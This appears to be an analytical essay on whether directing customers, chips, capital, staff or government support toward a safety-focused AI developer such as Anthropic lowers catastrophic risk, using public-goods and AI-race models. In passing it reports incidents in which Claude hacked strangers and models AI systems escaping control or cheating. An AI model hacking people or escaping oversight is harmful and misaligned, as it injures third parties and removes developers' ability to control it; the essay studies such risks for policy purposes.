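According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for a stock market listing only days before an earlier call for developers to slow down or pause, and observers linked its safety message to its valuation. The timing is weak evidence for that link, because a company makes many statements during the months it takes to prepare a listing, and a call to slow down could deter investors as easily as attract them.

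A different criticism accepts that the company is sincere. *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) argues that the company's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. If A's managers sincerely believe that the world is safer when A leads, they would have a good reason to put the next unit of compute into staying ahead instead of into safety research. The more firmly they believe this, the lower A's marginal safety share could be.

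After the White House reached an agreement with AI companies in September 2026, Anthropic commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, included the remark in a list of nine criticisms, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with a long reply from Amodei.

Four of Calvin's items concern growth: designing chips, signing $500 billion of compute deals, letting Claude lead more of the company's research, and using large amounts of compute to speed up AI R&D. Amodei answered that these were ordinary business and predated the company's call for a slowdown. The four items are weak evidence about Anthropic's concern, because any developer that wants to stay at the frontier has to do much the same, whether or not it is concerned about safety.

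Calvin's other complaints are more telling because they involve constraints that Anthropic loosened or resisted. The company dropped its promise to slow or stop on its own if it could not show that its models were safe enough. It wrote a second set of safety rules that put no binding requirements on models it uses internally. It also gave Congress a draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state AI law.

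In a letter to Congress, Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration, rather than misaligned goals, for incidents in which Claude hacked strangers. It later walked back that account. Amodei said the changes to the safety rules were necessary for flexibility, and agreed that the company could have better handled the letter, the bill and the remark about second place.

In response, he listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a cost to its business. They include supporting the California frontier AI law SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying the release of its Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund. He thinks these far outweigh Calvin's list.

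An action is good evidence of concern if a company that cared only about profit would not have taken it. The items on Amodei's list vary in strength by that test. A law like SB 53 also binds rivals and may cost them more if Anthropic already meets its requirements. Holding back a finished model and turning away paying customers are harder to explain as ways of making money, although a company might do either to avoid a scandal or a dispute with its government.

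The gift of stock is the largest item by dollar value. At the listing price, 5% of Anthropic would be worth $75 billion, about 200 times the estimated cost of its safety compute in the first half of 2026. But the gift is to a fund with broad public aims, and it doesn't commit the company to spending a larger share of its compute on safety.

Mowshowitz accepts that the company made substantial sacrifices in taking these actions, though he thinks that in several cases other considerations forced it to act. He concludes that a company can be the best available and still not be good enough. This fits the first premise better than either side's list does, because the premise requires only that the concerned developer do more for safety with an additional unit of compute or market share than its rivals would. Anthropic could meet that requirement while falling well short of what the danger calls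 for. It could also fail to meet it despite an admirable record, if its rivals would do as much or more with the same unit.

A listing could make the test easier. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish how they divide their compute, perhaps every two weeks, and to have an outside auditor check the figures. They recommend moving these disclosures as soon as possible into documents where false statements carry real liability, such as financial reports. Anthropic now has to publish such reports. If it included its safety share each quarter, calculated the same way each time, investors and critics could see how the share changed as the company grew.

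The main obstacle is deciding what counts as safety research. Dean and Larsen warn that a developer under pressure could label capability work as something else, even without intending to deceive. They argue that a basic version of their method would not withstand that pressure, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough to verify a major slowdown, which in their example cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. But if the error were 6% of total compute, it would be larger than Anthropic's entire estimated safety share.

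## Does support for one developer take anything from the others?

A developer's safety share measures how it uses a new unit of resources, not where that unit came from. Warr's theorem applies to transfers of a fixed total between contributors, but a customer who signs up with Anthropic, or an investor who buys its shares, may take little or nothing from a rival.

Start again from budgets of 70 for A and 130 for B, with 40 units spent on safety and 160 on everything else. The table compares three ways of changing those budgets by 30 units:

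| Change | A's budget | B's budget | Total safety effort | A's other spending | B's other spending | All other spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 130 | 40 | 40 | 120 | 160 |
| A gains 30 of new money | 100 | 130 | 50 | 50 | 130 | 180 |
| 30 moves from B to A | 100 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| B loses 30 and A gains nothing | 70 | 100 | 35 | 35 | 100 | 135 |

When A receives 30 units of new money, it raises its safety spending to 50. B then stops contributing to safety and spends its whole budget on its own products and capability research. Total safety spending rises by 10 units and other spending rises by 20, half of it at B.

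Moving the 30 units from B to A also brings safety effort to 50, so a funder who looked only at safety effort could not tell the two cases apart. But the move leaves B with 100 units for its other spending, compared with 130 when none of A's gain comes from B. If B supplies only part of the gain, safety effort is still 50, and B's other spending falls below its original 120 only if B supplies more than a third. The exact fraction depends on the invented preferences, but a third is a rough benchmark for judging real forms of support.

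### Customers

AI customers can leave quickly. *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported from the company's filing that Anthropic's customers pay mostly for what they use and that much of its revenue is not under long-term contract. But Anthropic's spending commitments run for years and now exceed $895 billion, with about half due before the end of 2030.

So far, though, the market has grown so fast that Anthropic's success has not shrunk OpenAI's revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the two companies' combined annualised revenue at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. Anthropic's revenue grew from $9 billion to $65 billion. OpenAI's share of the combined figure fell from about 70% to 38%, but its revenue roughly doubled, from about $21 billion to $40 billion.

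The revenue figures don't show how much OpenAI lost, because that depends on what Anthropic's new customers would have done otherwise. If the market would have grown just as much and the two companies had kept their old shares, OpenAI's revenue would have reached about $73 billion, which means it lost about 60 cents for each dollar Anthropic gained. If the new customers were paying for work they would not otherwise have given to any AI model, OpenAI lost nothing.

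Economists have studied a similar choice among shoppers. *Green Markets and Private Provision of Public Goods* (Kotchen, 2006) analyses what happens when people who could buy an ordinary product and donate separately to an environmental cause can instead buy a green product that combines the two. Offering the green product can help or harm the environment. *A Generalized Impure Public Good and Linear Characteristics Model of Green Consumption* (Chan and Kotchen, 2012) explains how the harm can arise when organic food becomes better for the environment. A shopper may buy more of it and cut donations by so much that their total contribution falls.

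The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose a buyer has $100 and values AI service (X) and contributions to safety (Y) according to √X + √Y. If only ordinary AI is for sale, the buyer spends $50 on it and gives $50 to independent safety research. Then A offers a product in which each dollar provides 80 cents' worth of service and 40 cents' worth of safety effort. The buyer spends about $95 on A's product and donates the other $5. The buyer now gets $76 worth of service but contributes only $43 to safety, down from $50.

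A's product has made service cheaper relative to safety, and this buyer readily substitutes one for the other. If the buyer had logarithmic preferences like A's and B's, the contribution would have stayed at $50. Most AI customers probably gave nothing to begin with, so they have no donation to cut. The warning applies better to philanthropists who might count shares in a careful developer as a replacement for grants.

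Green buyers can also trade places with other buyers. *When Green Markets Backfire*, which summarises work by Fabian Herweg, Botond Kőszegi and Klaus Schmidt, explains that the effect of a green market depends on how demand from green buyers compares with the green supply. Suppose developer A is at its capacity of 60 customers, 40 of whom don't care about safety. Ten customers who do care leave developer B for A. To make room, A raises its prices or limits use, and ten of the indifferent customers move to B. Both developers end up with as many customers as before.

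Anthropic was close to this position in the spring of 2026. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reported that Anthropic was metering use during peak weekday hours, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying customers held up by usage limits and outages. Until new chips arrive, extra demand for Claude lets Anthropic charge more but not serve many more people.

Some of the money also goes to competitors. Anthropic spent 58% of its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元，占营收58%* (2026). It rents some of this capacity from Google, so when a business switches from Gemini to Claude, part of its payment still goes to Google.

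### Chips and cloud capacity

In November 2026, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and about the same amount every four days in the third quarter of 2026, when its spending for the quarter was nearly $10 billion. At the estimated rates, Anthropic's spending grows by about a third each year relative to OpenAI's, but OpenAI is hardly being deprived of compute if its own spending triples annually.

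When prices rise, growth in spending overstates growth in chips. Epoch AI reported in May that the price of an hour on an AI chip had risen about 30% during the year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause. Anthropic's third-quarter bill included $5 billion of short-term commitments, which TMTPost described as priced well above multi-year contracts. A company pays such a premium only when it can't get enough capacity through longer contracts, so chips were clearly scarce.

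Scarcity means that somebody gives up the chips that Anthropic gets, though not necessarily a frontier developer. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates for the end of 2025, measured in the equivalent of Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Developer | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million |
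| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million |

The world had about 16 million chips in operation, by Epoch AI's main estimate. If Anthropic rented 100 more while the total stayed fixed, and every other user gave up chips in proportion to what it had, the four rivals would lose about 33 between them, including 12 at OpenAI. The other 67 would come from smaller companies, recommendation systems and everyone else.

That is close to the one-third benchmark, but the proportional rule is crude. Frontier developers could bear more of the loss than the rule implies because they compete hardest for the newest chips, or less because they can outbid most other users.

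Supply also grows in response to demand, though this takes time. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You). Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, in the third quarter of 2026. That was twice as much as in the previous quarter, and more compute than any of the five developers was using at the end of 2025. High prices encourage chipmakers to expand production, so part of Anthropic's demand eventually leads to chips that would not otherwise exist.

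Newer chips also do more of the work that customers pay for. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing power grew 2.6-fold. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found in June that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, appeared to be outrunning supply by a wide margin.

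The argument for moving compute between developers assumes that they compete directly for chips. So far this is only partly true, but the competition is likely to become more direct. Epoch AI worked through a simple case in which OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's compute and grow a third faster than the total. Their combined share would reach 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. If they then split that 80% equally, 67 of Anthropic's next 100 chips would come from OpenAI under the proportional rule, compared with 12 at the end of 2025.

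### Investors

Money for AI has been easier to find than chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind a programme of data centres and chips that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. Much of the money came from lenders who wanted steady payments and had no evident interest in safety. Investors committed $34.5 billion for the chips alone. Broadcom promised to cover part of any loss on $30 billion of that, and lenders supplied the other $4.5 billion without Broadcom's backing, at 8.5% interest.

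These loans could help OpenAI too. Broadcom and the lead lenders describe the deal as the start of a platform to finance chips for several frontier developers, including OpenAI, through 2028. If Anthropic pays on time, its record will make the next loan cheaper for whichever developer takes it.

The stock market connects the two companies in a similar way. Pejic argues that Anthropic's listing made it harder for OpenAI to go public, mainly because of the price. The listing valued Anthropic at a quarter less than expected, which gave investors a lower valuation to compare OpenAI with. A sharp rise in Anthropic's shares would have suggested that the market could absorb another large AI listing. By this reasoning, investors who bid up a careful developer's shares make it easier for its rival to raise money.

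The Information, introducing a panel of executives from three cloud companies, called capital, not compute, the main bottleneck in building AI infrastructure. If that is right, lending to Anthropic is more likely to reduce what OpenAI can borrow. But for now, the size of Anthropic's loans suggests that capital is not the main bottleneck, at least for a developer whose suppliers will guarantee its debts.

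*A Theory of Socially Responsible Investment* (Oehmke and Opp, 2024) shows why plentiful capital matters. In its model, a company can produce cleanly or use a dirty method that earns more. Ordinary investors care only about returns and have as much money as any company could want. A socially responsible fund has less money. If the fund aims to own only clean companies, it buys shares in those that would have been clean anyway. Dirty companies get their money from ordinary investors, and production does not change.

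A fund makes a difference only if it considers what would have happened without its investment and accepts a lower return to change that outcome. For example, a fund that lent a developer $1 billion at one percentage point below the market rate would give up $10 million a year. In return, the developer should be willing to accept a condition that costs it up to that much, such as doing safety research it would not otherwise have done. An investor who pays the market price for Anthropic's shares gives up no return and can't ask for anything in exchange, because someone else would have bought the shares anyway.

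On this reasoning, responsible investors' limited money may do the most good at a company with a poor record. Oehmke and Opp rank investments by the harm they avoid per dollar, so a dirty company that would change its methods can rank above a clean one that wouldn't. A lender who could persuade B to do more safety work might therefore achieve more than one who added to A's budget. The model supports funding the clean company in one case, when a lack of money keeps it smaller than it should be. That case covers a careful start-up that can't raise enough to do its work, but probably not Anthropic after its listing.

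### What happens to the company that loses capital

Green investors try to reward clean companies, and many also avoid dirty ones. Avoiding them raises their cost of capital, the return they must offer to get money. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, found that this can backfire. High-emission "brown" companies pollute more when capital becomes more expensive, while "green" companies hardly change when it becomes cheaper.

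A higher cost of capital favours products that earn money sooner, because it reduces the value of later earnings more. Suppose B can launch a rushed product that earns $10 million a year indefinitely, or a carefully tested one that earns $5 million next year and 5% more each year after that. The value of each is next year's earnings divided by the difference between the cost of capital and the growth rate. At a cost of capital of 10%, both are worth $100 million. At 12%, the rushed product is worth $83 million and the tested one $71 million.

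An earlier version of the paper, Hartzmark and Shue (2023), describes evidence from companies between 2002 and 2020. Browner companies had more room to change their emissions. The average company in the brownest fifth emitted 261 times as much per dollar of revenue as one in the greenest fifth, and its emissions changed about 150 times as much from year to year. To separate the effect of money from a company's own decisions, the researchers looked at how well the rest of its industry had done in the stock market. Brown companies became dirtier after bad years for their industry, and also when they came close to default.

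Part of this applies to AI. OpenAI depends on outside money, and Pejic puts its third-quarter operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's, though the two companies' accounts are not fully comparable. If investors stopped funding OpenAI, safety research with no early payoff would be an obvious target for cuts. Anthropic, which reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for that quarter, could face the same pressure.

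AI developers differ from the green companies in the study in three ways, two of which favour shifting resources. First, the green companies were mostly insurers, banks and health-care companies, which can't replace a cement maker's output however much money they receive. AI developers sell close substitutes, so one developer's growth can replace another's. Second, the green companies had almost no emissions left to cut, whereas a careful AI developer builds the same kind of technology as its rivals, and more money could make it considerably safer. Third, more money could also make it considerably more dangerous.

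The other difference depends on what kind of harm one fears. Hartzmark and Shue measured emissions per dollar of revenue, and they acknowledge that a company under enough financial pressure will shrink and emit less in total. Suppose B's models cause harm in 5% of 60 uses, or 3 cases. If a shortage of money raised the rate to 6% but cut B's business to 45 uses, there would be 2.7 cases, and people would be slightly safer. But if the harm is a loss of control that B alone could cause, fewer uses would not offset a rise in that risk from 5% to 6%. People would be less safe unless B became too poor to build the system that could cause it.

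It is also uncertain whether investors who care about safety could raise a developer's cost of capital. Research that Hartzmark and Shue cite found that managers of brown (high-emission) companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to that of green companies between 2016 and 2021. But sustainable investing involved about $35 trillion by 2020, and investors are not withholding a comparable sum from the less concerned AI developers.

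Investors could instead offer cheaper funding to any developer that improves. Green investors have mostly done this badly, because they reward percentage reductions in emissions, which are easiest for companies that emit little. AI investors could easily make the same mistake. A developer that cuts its rate of cheating from 0.8% to 0.4% has halved it but prevents only 4 cases in every 1,000 runs, while one that goes from 60% to 50% prevents 100 with a reduction of only a sixth.

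### Staff

People are the resource closest to a pure transfer, because when a researcher leaves B for A, B loses someone who is hard to replace. How much this helps safety depends on who moves. Those who care most about safety are the most likely to join a company for its safety reputation, and they may have been doing safety work or arguing for caution at B.

In the earlier case, A's systems have a 1% chance of escaping control and B's have a 5% chance. If B's best safety researchers join A, A's risk might fall to 0.5% and B's rise to 6%. The risk that at least one system escapes would then rise from 5.95% to about 6.5%. The transfer looks much better if the people who move had been working on capability at B and do safety research at A, since it slows B's model development and adds to safety effort.

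Amodei has tried to make these departures influence the companies that lose people. According to a December 2026 headline in Fortune, he asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down, and expects a company that hears this five times to get "really sick of it". The rival could then stop its losses by changing whatever put the candidates off. Research by Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier, which Oehmke and Opp discuss, similarly concluded that for shareholders, selling a dirty company's shares regardless of what it does can work less well than threatening to sell unless it changes.

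### Governments

A government can take resources from a developer without giving them to anyone else, as in the last row of the table. B loses 30 units, and other spending falls from 160 to 135. Safety effort also falls, from 40 to 35, because B stops contributing to it and A replaces only half of B's contribution.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. When chips are scarce, these export controls also act as a transfer, because the chips that Chinese companies can't buy go to other customers. But the controls favour every developer outside China, including those least concerned about safety. They would move resources toward safety-concerned developers only if the Chinese companies that lose chips care less about catastrophe than the average buyer who gets them, which a company's nationality doesn't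 establish.

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, though chip controls are only one possible reason. They are much less far behind in capability. Among models that anyone can download, the strongest at hacking tasks comes from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, and it performs about as well as the best closed models did six or seven months earlier. Taking revenue and chips from a developer may therefore delay its most dangerous models by much less than the loss of resources suggests.

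The US government has also moved business away from the developer that most publicly describes itself as safety-concerned. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026).

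The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

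The military still needs AI models, so the work that Anthropic loses probably goes almost entirely to its competitors. The designation is therefore closer to a one-for-one transfer than most of what investors or customers do, but it moves business in the opposite direction from the one that supporters of careful developers want. The amount seems modest for now, given that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the quarter that ended five days after the ruling, twelve times what it had been a year earlier.

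The terms of the transfer may matter more than its size. Anthropic lost the business by insisting on limits on how the military could use its models. Developers that want military contracts now have a reason not to ask for the same limits, even if they would have asked for them before.

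## Does giving one developer more compute make the race safer or faster?

In Warr's model, a developer gains nothing by being ahead of its rivals. But if the first developer to build very powerful AI wins a large prize, each chip a developer uses for safety also lowers that developer's chance of winning. A transfer of compute then changes how many chips each developer can use for safety without losing the race.

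### When skimping on safety wins

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that much later work builds on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score wins.

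If the winner's safety is 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of working and a 40% chance of causing a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins and the rival's AI works, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, says enmity could be low if being first brings only a modest advantage.

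Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader chooses s, the second team gets almost s − Δ by overtaking it and s(1 − e) by letting it win. The two are equal when

s = Δ/e

A leader that chose more safety than this would lose the race, and it has no reason to choose less. If its lead is larger than e, it can choose complete safety.

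The table shows what this means for two developers whose enmity is 0.5, when capability moves from B, which starts ahead, to A:

| A's capability | B's capability | Lead | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 40% |
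| 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0% |

Risk rises until A and B are level, then falls, returning to 40% only when A leads by as much as B once did. Supporters who can help A catch up but not pull that far ahead make the race more dangerous.

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity, so their model has no safety-concerned developer. In the model, the leader's safety level depends on the second team's enmity, which determines how much risk that team will take to overtake it. Suppose a more careful developer, A, has an enmity of 0.5 and its rival, B, has an enmity of 1. If B leads by 0.3, A would rather let B win than take large risks, so B can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6. If A leads by 0.3, B will take almost any risk to overtake it, so A has to lower its safety level to 0.3 to stay ahead. Putting the more careful developer in front by the same distance raises the risk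 of disaster from 40% to 70%. A would need a lead of 0.6 to be as safe as B was with 0.3.

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. The simplest case is when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Every team then chooses the same safety level and is equally likely to win. A team that reduces safety improves its chance of winning, but it faces the added risk of its own AI failing only when it wins, which is half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

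The next table gives the risk when capabilities range from 0 to 1:

| Number of teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

The exception is that more teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. If capability ranges from 0 to 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.0% with five teams and 4.7% with two.

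These figures assume that the developer with even the smallest advantage always wins the race. In practice, a developer that is slightly behind can still win by luck. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that races are usually less dangerous when small leads matter less, and that knowing rivals' capabilities can reduce the risk, because competitors may discover that they are far apart and compete less hard. A tie at the real frontier should therefore carry less risk than the 100% in the table.

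### Cheaper compute for one developer

Capability is fixed in that model, so developers cannot buy more of it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. They then ask what happens when a government or supplier makes compute cheaper for one developer or for all of them. Their model is therefore the closest to the question of shifting resources.

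A developer's performance p and the odds s that it avoids causing a disaster are

p = b × (compute for performance)^β

s = a × (compute for safety)^α ÷ p^θ

Here a and b measure how productive the developer is, and α and β measure how fast safety and performance improve with compute. The exponent θ sets how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. At θ = 2, doubling performance divides the odds of safety by four.

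A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance, so a small lead brings a slightly better chance instead of certain victory. The prize is worth 1, and the winner collects it only if there is no disaster. A disaster costs every developer d, whoever caused it. In the main version, each developer's system can cause one, whether or not that developer wins. With σ for the probability that none does, a developer's payoff is

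σ × (chance of winning) − (1 − σ) × d − cost of compute

Jensen and colleagues solved the model by computer. They tested each claim on many combinations of values but did not prove it, so the claims are well supported but could fail for values they didn't test.

An example using their equations shows how the main results arise. Developers A and B are identical, with a = 10, b = 1, α = β = 0.5, θ = 2 and d = 1. All these values are invented, so the pattern matters more than the percentages:

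| Price A pays | Price B pays | A's chance of winning | Safety share of A's compute | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 29% | 7.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 35% | 8.5% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 57% | 36% | 7.8% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 69% | 56% | 7.9% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 81% | 82% | 6.7% |
| 0.001 | 1 | 88% | 95% | 5.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 63% | 38% | 7.0% |

Halving the price of compute for both developers raises the risk. If a developer uses four times as much compute for both safety and performance, its performance doubles. The extra safety compute doubles its odds of avoiding a disaster, but the extra performance cuts them to a quarter, so they halve overall. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute makes identical developers less safe when θ is greater than α/β (1 here) and safer when θ is smaller.

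Halving the price of compute for A alone also raises the risk, though by less. A uses 2.3 times as much compute for safety as before, and safety's share of its compute rises from 29% to 36%. But its odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about a tenth, because its system is 30% more capable. If a developer in this position published its safety share, it would seem more careful even though its models had become more dangerous.

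A very large discount lowers the risk instead. Once A is likely to win, more performance hardly improves its chances, so it can put nearly all its additional compute into safety. B has little chance of winning and builds a weaker system, which is easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues found that a low enough price for one developer can bring the probability of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. In the example, however, the risk doesn't fall below its starting point until A's price drops to somewhere between a tenth and a hundredth of B's.

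This result also depends on the prize being fixed. If more capable AI is worth more to A even without a competitor, A has a reason to keep improving performance after B has dropped back. Real customers pay for better models, so a large lead might increase safety less than the table implies.

In the last row, A pays half as much as before and B pays twice as much. The risk falls to 7.0%. This change is more like taking chips from B than giving A new ones. A's own system is slightly riskier than at equal prices, but B builds a weaker and safer one. The same discount for A can therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the compute comes from B.

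### Is it better to help the developer that worries more?

Jensen and colleagues compared developers that differ in how hard they believe safety is to achieve. If only the winner can cause a disaster, and one developer thinks safety is far easier than the other does, subsidising the more worried one is better, because a developer that considers safety trivial will use little of any extra compute for it. But when their beliefs differ only moderately, helping the worried developer is often the worse choice. If any developer can cause a disaster, even a very large difference in beliefs doesn't guarantee that helping the worried one is better.

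Under another definition, closer to the usual meaning of concern, one developer believes a disaster would be worse than the other does. For many combinations of parameter values, it was then better to subsidise the *less* concerned developer. That developer is quicker to cut corners under pressure, so subsidising its rival makes it cut more, and the careful developer may not be able to make up for that. Subsidising the less concerned developer eases the pressure on it, and the careful one doesn't become reckless in response.

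In the numerical example, suppose A thinks the harm from a disaster would be twice the value of the prize, while B still thinks it would equal the prize. The risk is 6.4% when both pay full price. Halving A's price raises it to 6.8%, and halving B's raises it to 6.7%. In this case, a discount raises the risk by about the same amount whichever developer gets it.

Whether it is better to help the stronger or the weaker developer also depends on how much capability conflicts with safety. If more capable systems are much harder to keep safe, helping the developer that is better at performance is better than helping its competitor, because it widens the gap between them. If they are only a little harder to keep safe and any developer can cause a disaster, helping the weaker developer is better. Where the conflict is strongest, giving no subsidy is safest.

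All the developers in these comparisons want to win, and they value safety because they would lose the prize and more in a disaster. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer that cared only about safety would behave differently. A funder who found such a developer could ignore most of these warnings, but a company that sells frontier models to cover its costs is unlikely to care only about safety.

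### Why the number of developers matters

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents the third model, which concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe. The model separates how soon AGI arrives from how dangerous it is on arrival, which a single measure of risk would combine.

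If a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Each firm would prefer a slower race, but slowing down alone mostly helps a rival win, and it delays AGI less the more rivals there are.

With enough firms, the race becomes so dangerous that reaching AGI has a negative expected value even for the winner, but the firms race anyway. Dziuda explained in an article from UChicago Harris (2026) that a firm that stays out still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

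In an invented example, the winner gets 100 if all goes well, and every firm gets −100 in a catastrophe. With a 30% risk of catastrophe, winning is worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40. With a 60% risk, winning is worth −20, but losing to an equally risky rival is worth −60. At that higher risk, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, yet each still prefers winning to losing. This could explain why executives warn of disaster while spending billions to build AGI first, even if their warnings are sincere.

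Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Below the number at which winning stops being worthwhile, more resources also make AGI less dangerous on arrival, because firms spend some of them protecting what they would win. Above that number, more resources make AGI more dangerous, plausibly because firms are mainly trying not to lose to one another and use the extra resources to go faster.

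Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, which is different from giving one of them more compute. The result about resources concerns all firms at once, so it applies more directly to growth in the world's chip supply than to a gift to a single careful developer. A transfer of compute changes the number of firms only if it pushes one out or brings one in.

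Adding another developer to the race isn't always harmful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a government project that puts safety ahead of speed can improve the outcome in some circumstances, because it offers a safer route to AGI and can lead private firms to be more careful. They also found that when a private firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, its rivals should slow down. A careful start-up could have the same effect if its rivals believed it would stay slow. But if its supporters give it compute so that it can catch up with the leaders, rivals have good reason to see it as one more competitor.

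### How people behave when they fall behind

All of these models assume that developers calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simple race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Every Unsafe choice raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

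The researchers found no difference in how safely people played when the chance of a setback was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had expected safer play at 90%. Players' general willingness to take risks didn't predict their choices either. The interesting results came from a later, unplanned analysis of 338 players.

Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, with odds about 80% higher in the fullest version of the analysis. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This result is only suggestive, because it was barely significant in that version and not significant in another. Being ahead did not have this effect on players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves.

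If developers behave like these players, extending A's lead makes A more careful and B less careful. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, so in their model B's recklessness does harm only if B wins. But if either developer's system could escape control, extending A's lead might reduce the danger from A and increase the danger from B. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger. Its setbacks hurt only the player who had taken the risk, but fear of a catastrophe that would harm both developers might make the one that was behind more careful.

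### Starting from a tie

Two models of the race can give opposite results when the developers start out equal. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any move away from a tie makes the race safer, whichever developer gains. In Jensen and colleagues' model, giving one developer a moderate discount raises the risk if more capable systems are much harder to make safe.

They differ because extra capability does no damage in the first model and only changes how much pressure the second team puts on the leader. In the second model, the leader's additional compute also produces a more powerful system that is harder to control. The second model seems more realistic for frontier AI, and a funder who accepts it should want A's extra compute to come out of B's supply or to be enough to end the race.

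A campaign for the careful developer can also increase the risk by raising that developer's enmity toward its rival. In the case where B led by 0.3 and A's enmity was 0.5, the risk was 40%. If A's supporters persuaded it that a victory for B would be as bad as a disaster, A's enmity would rise to 1 and the risk to 70%, with no change in anyone's compute. Anthropic's remark that safety is impossible from second place comes close to this view. The belief that justifies giving a careful developer more compute may therefore make the race more dangerous while that developer is behind.

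### How close the frontier was in late 2026

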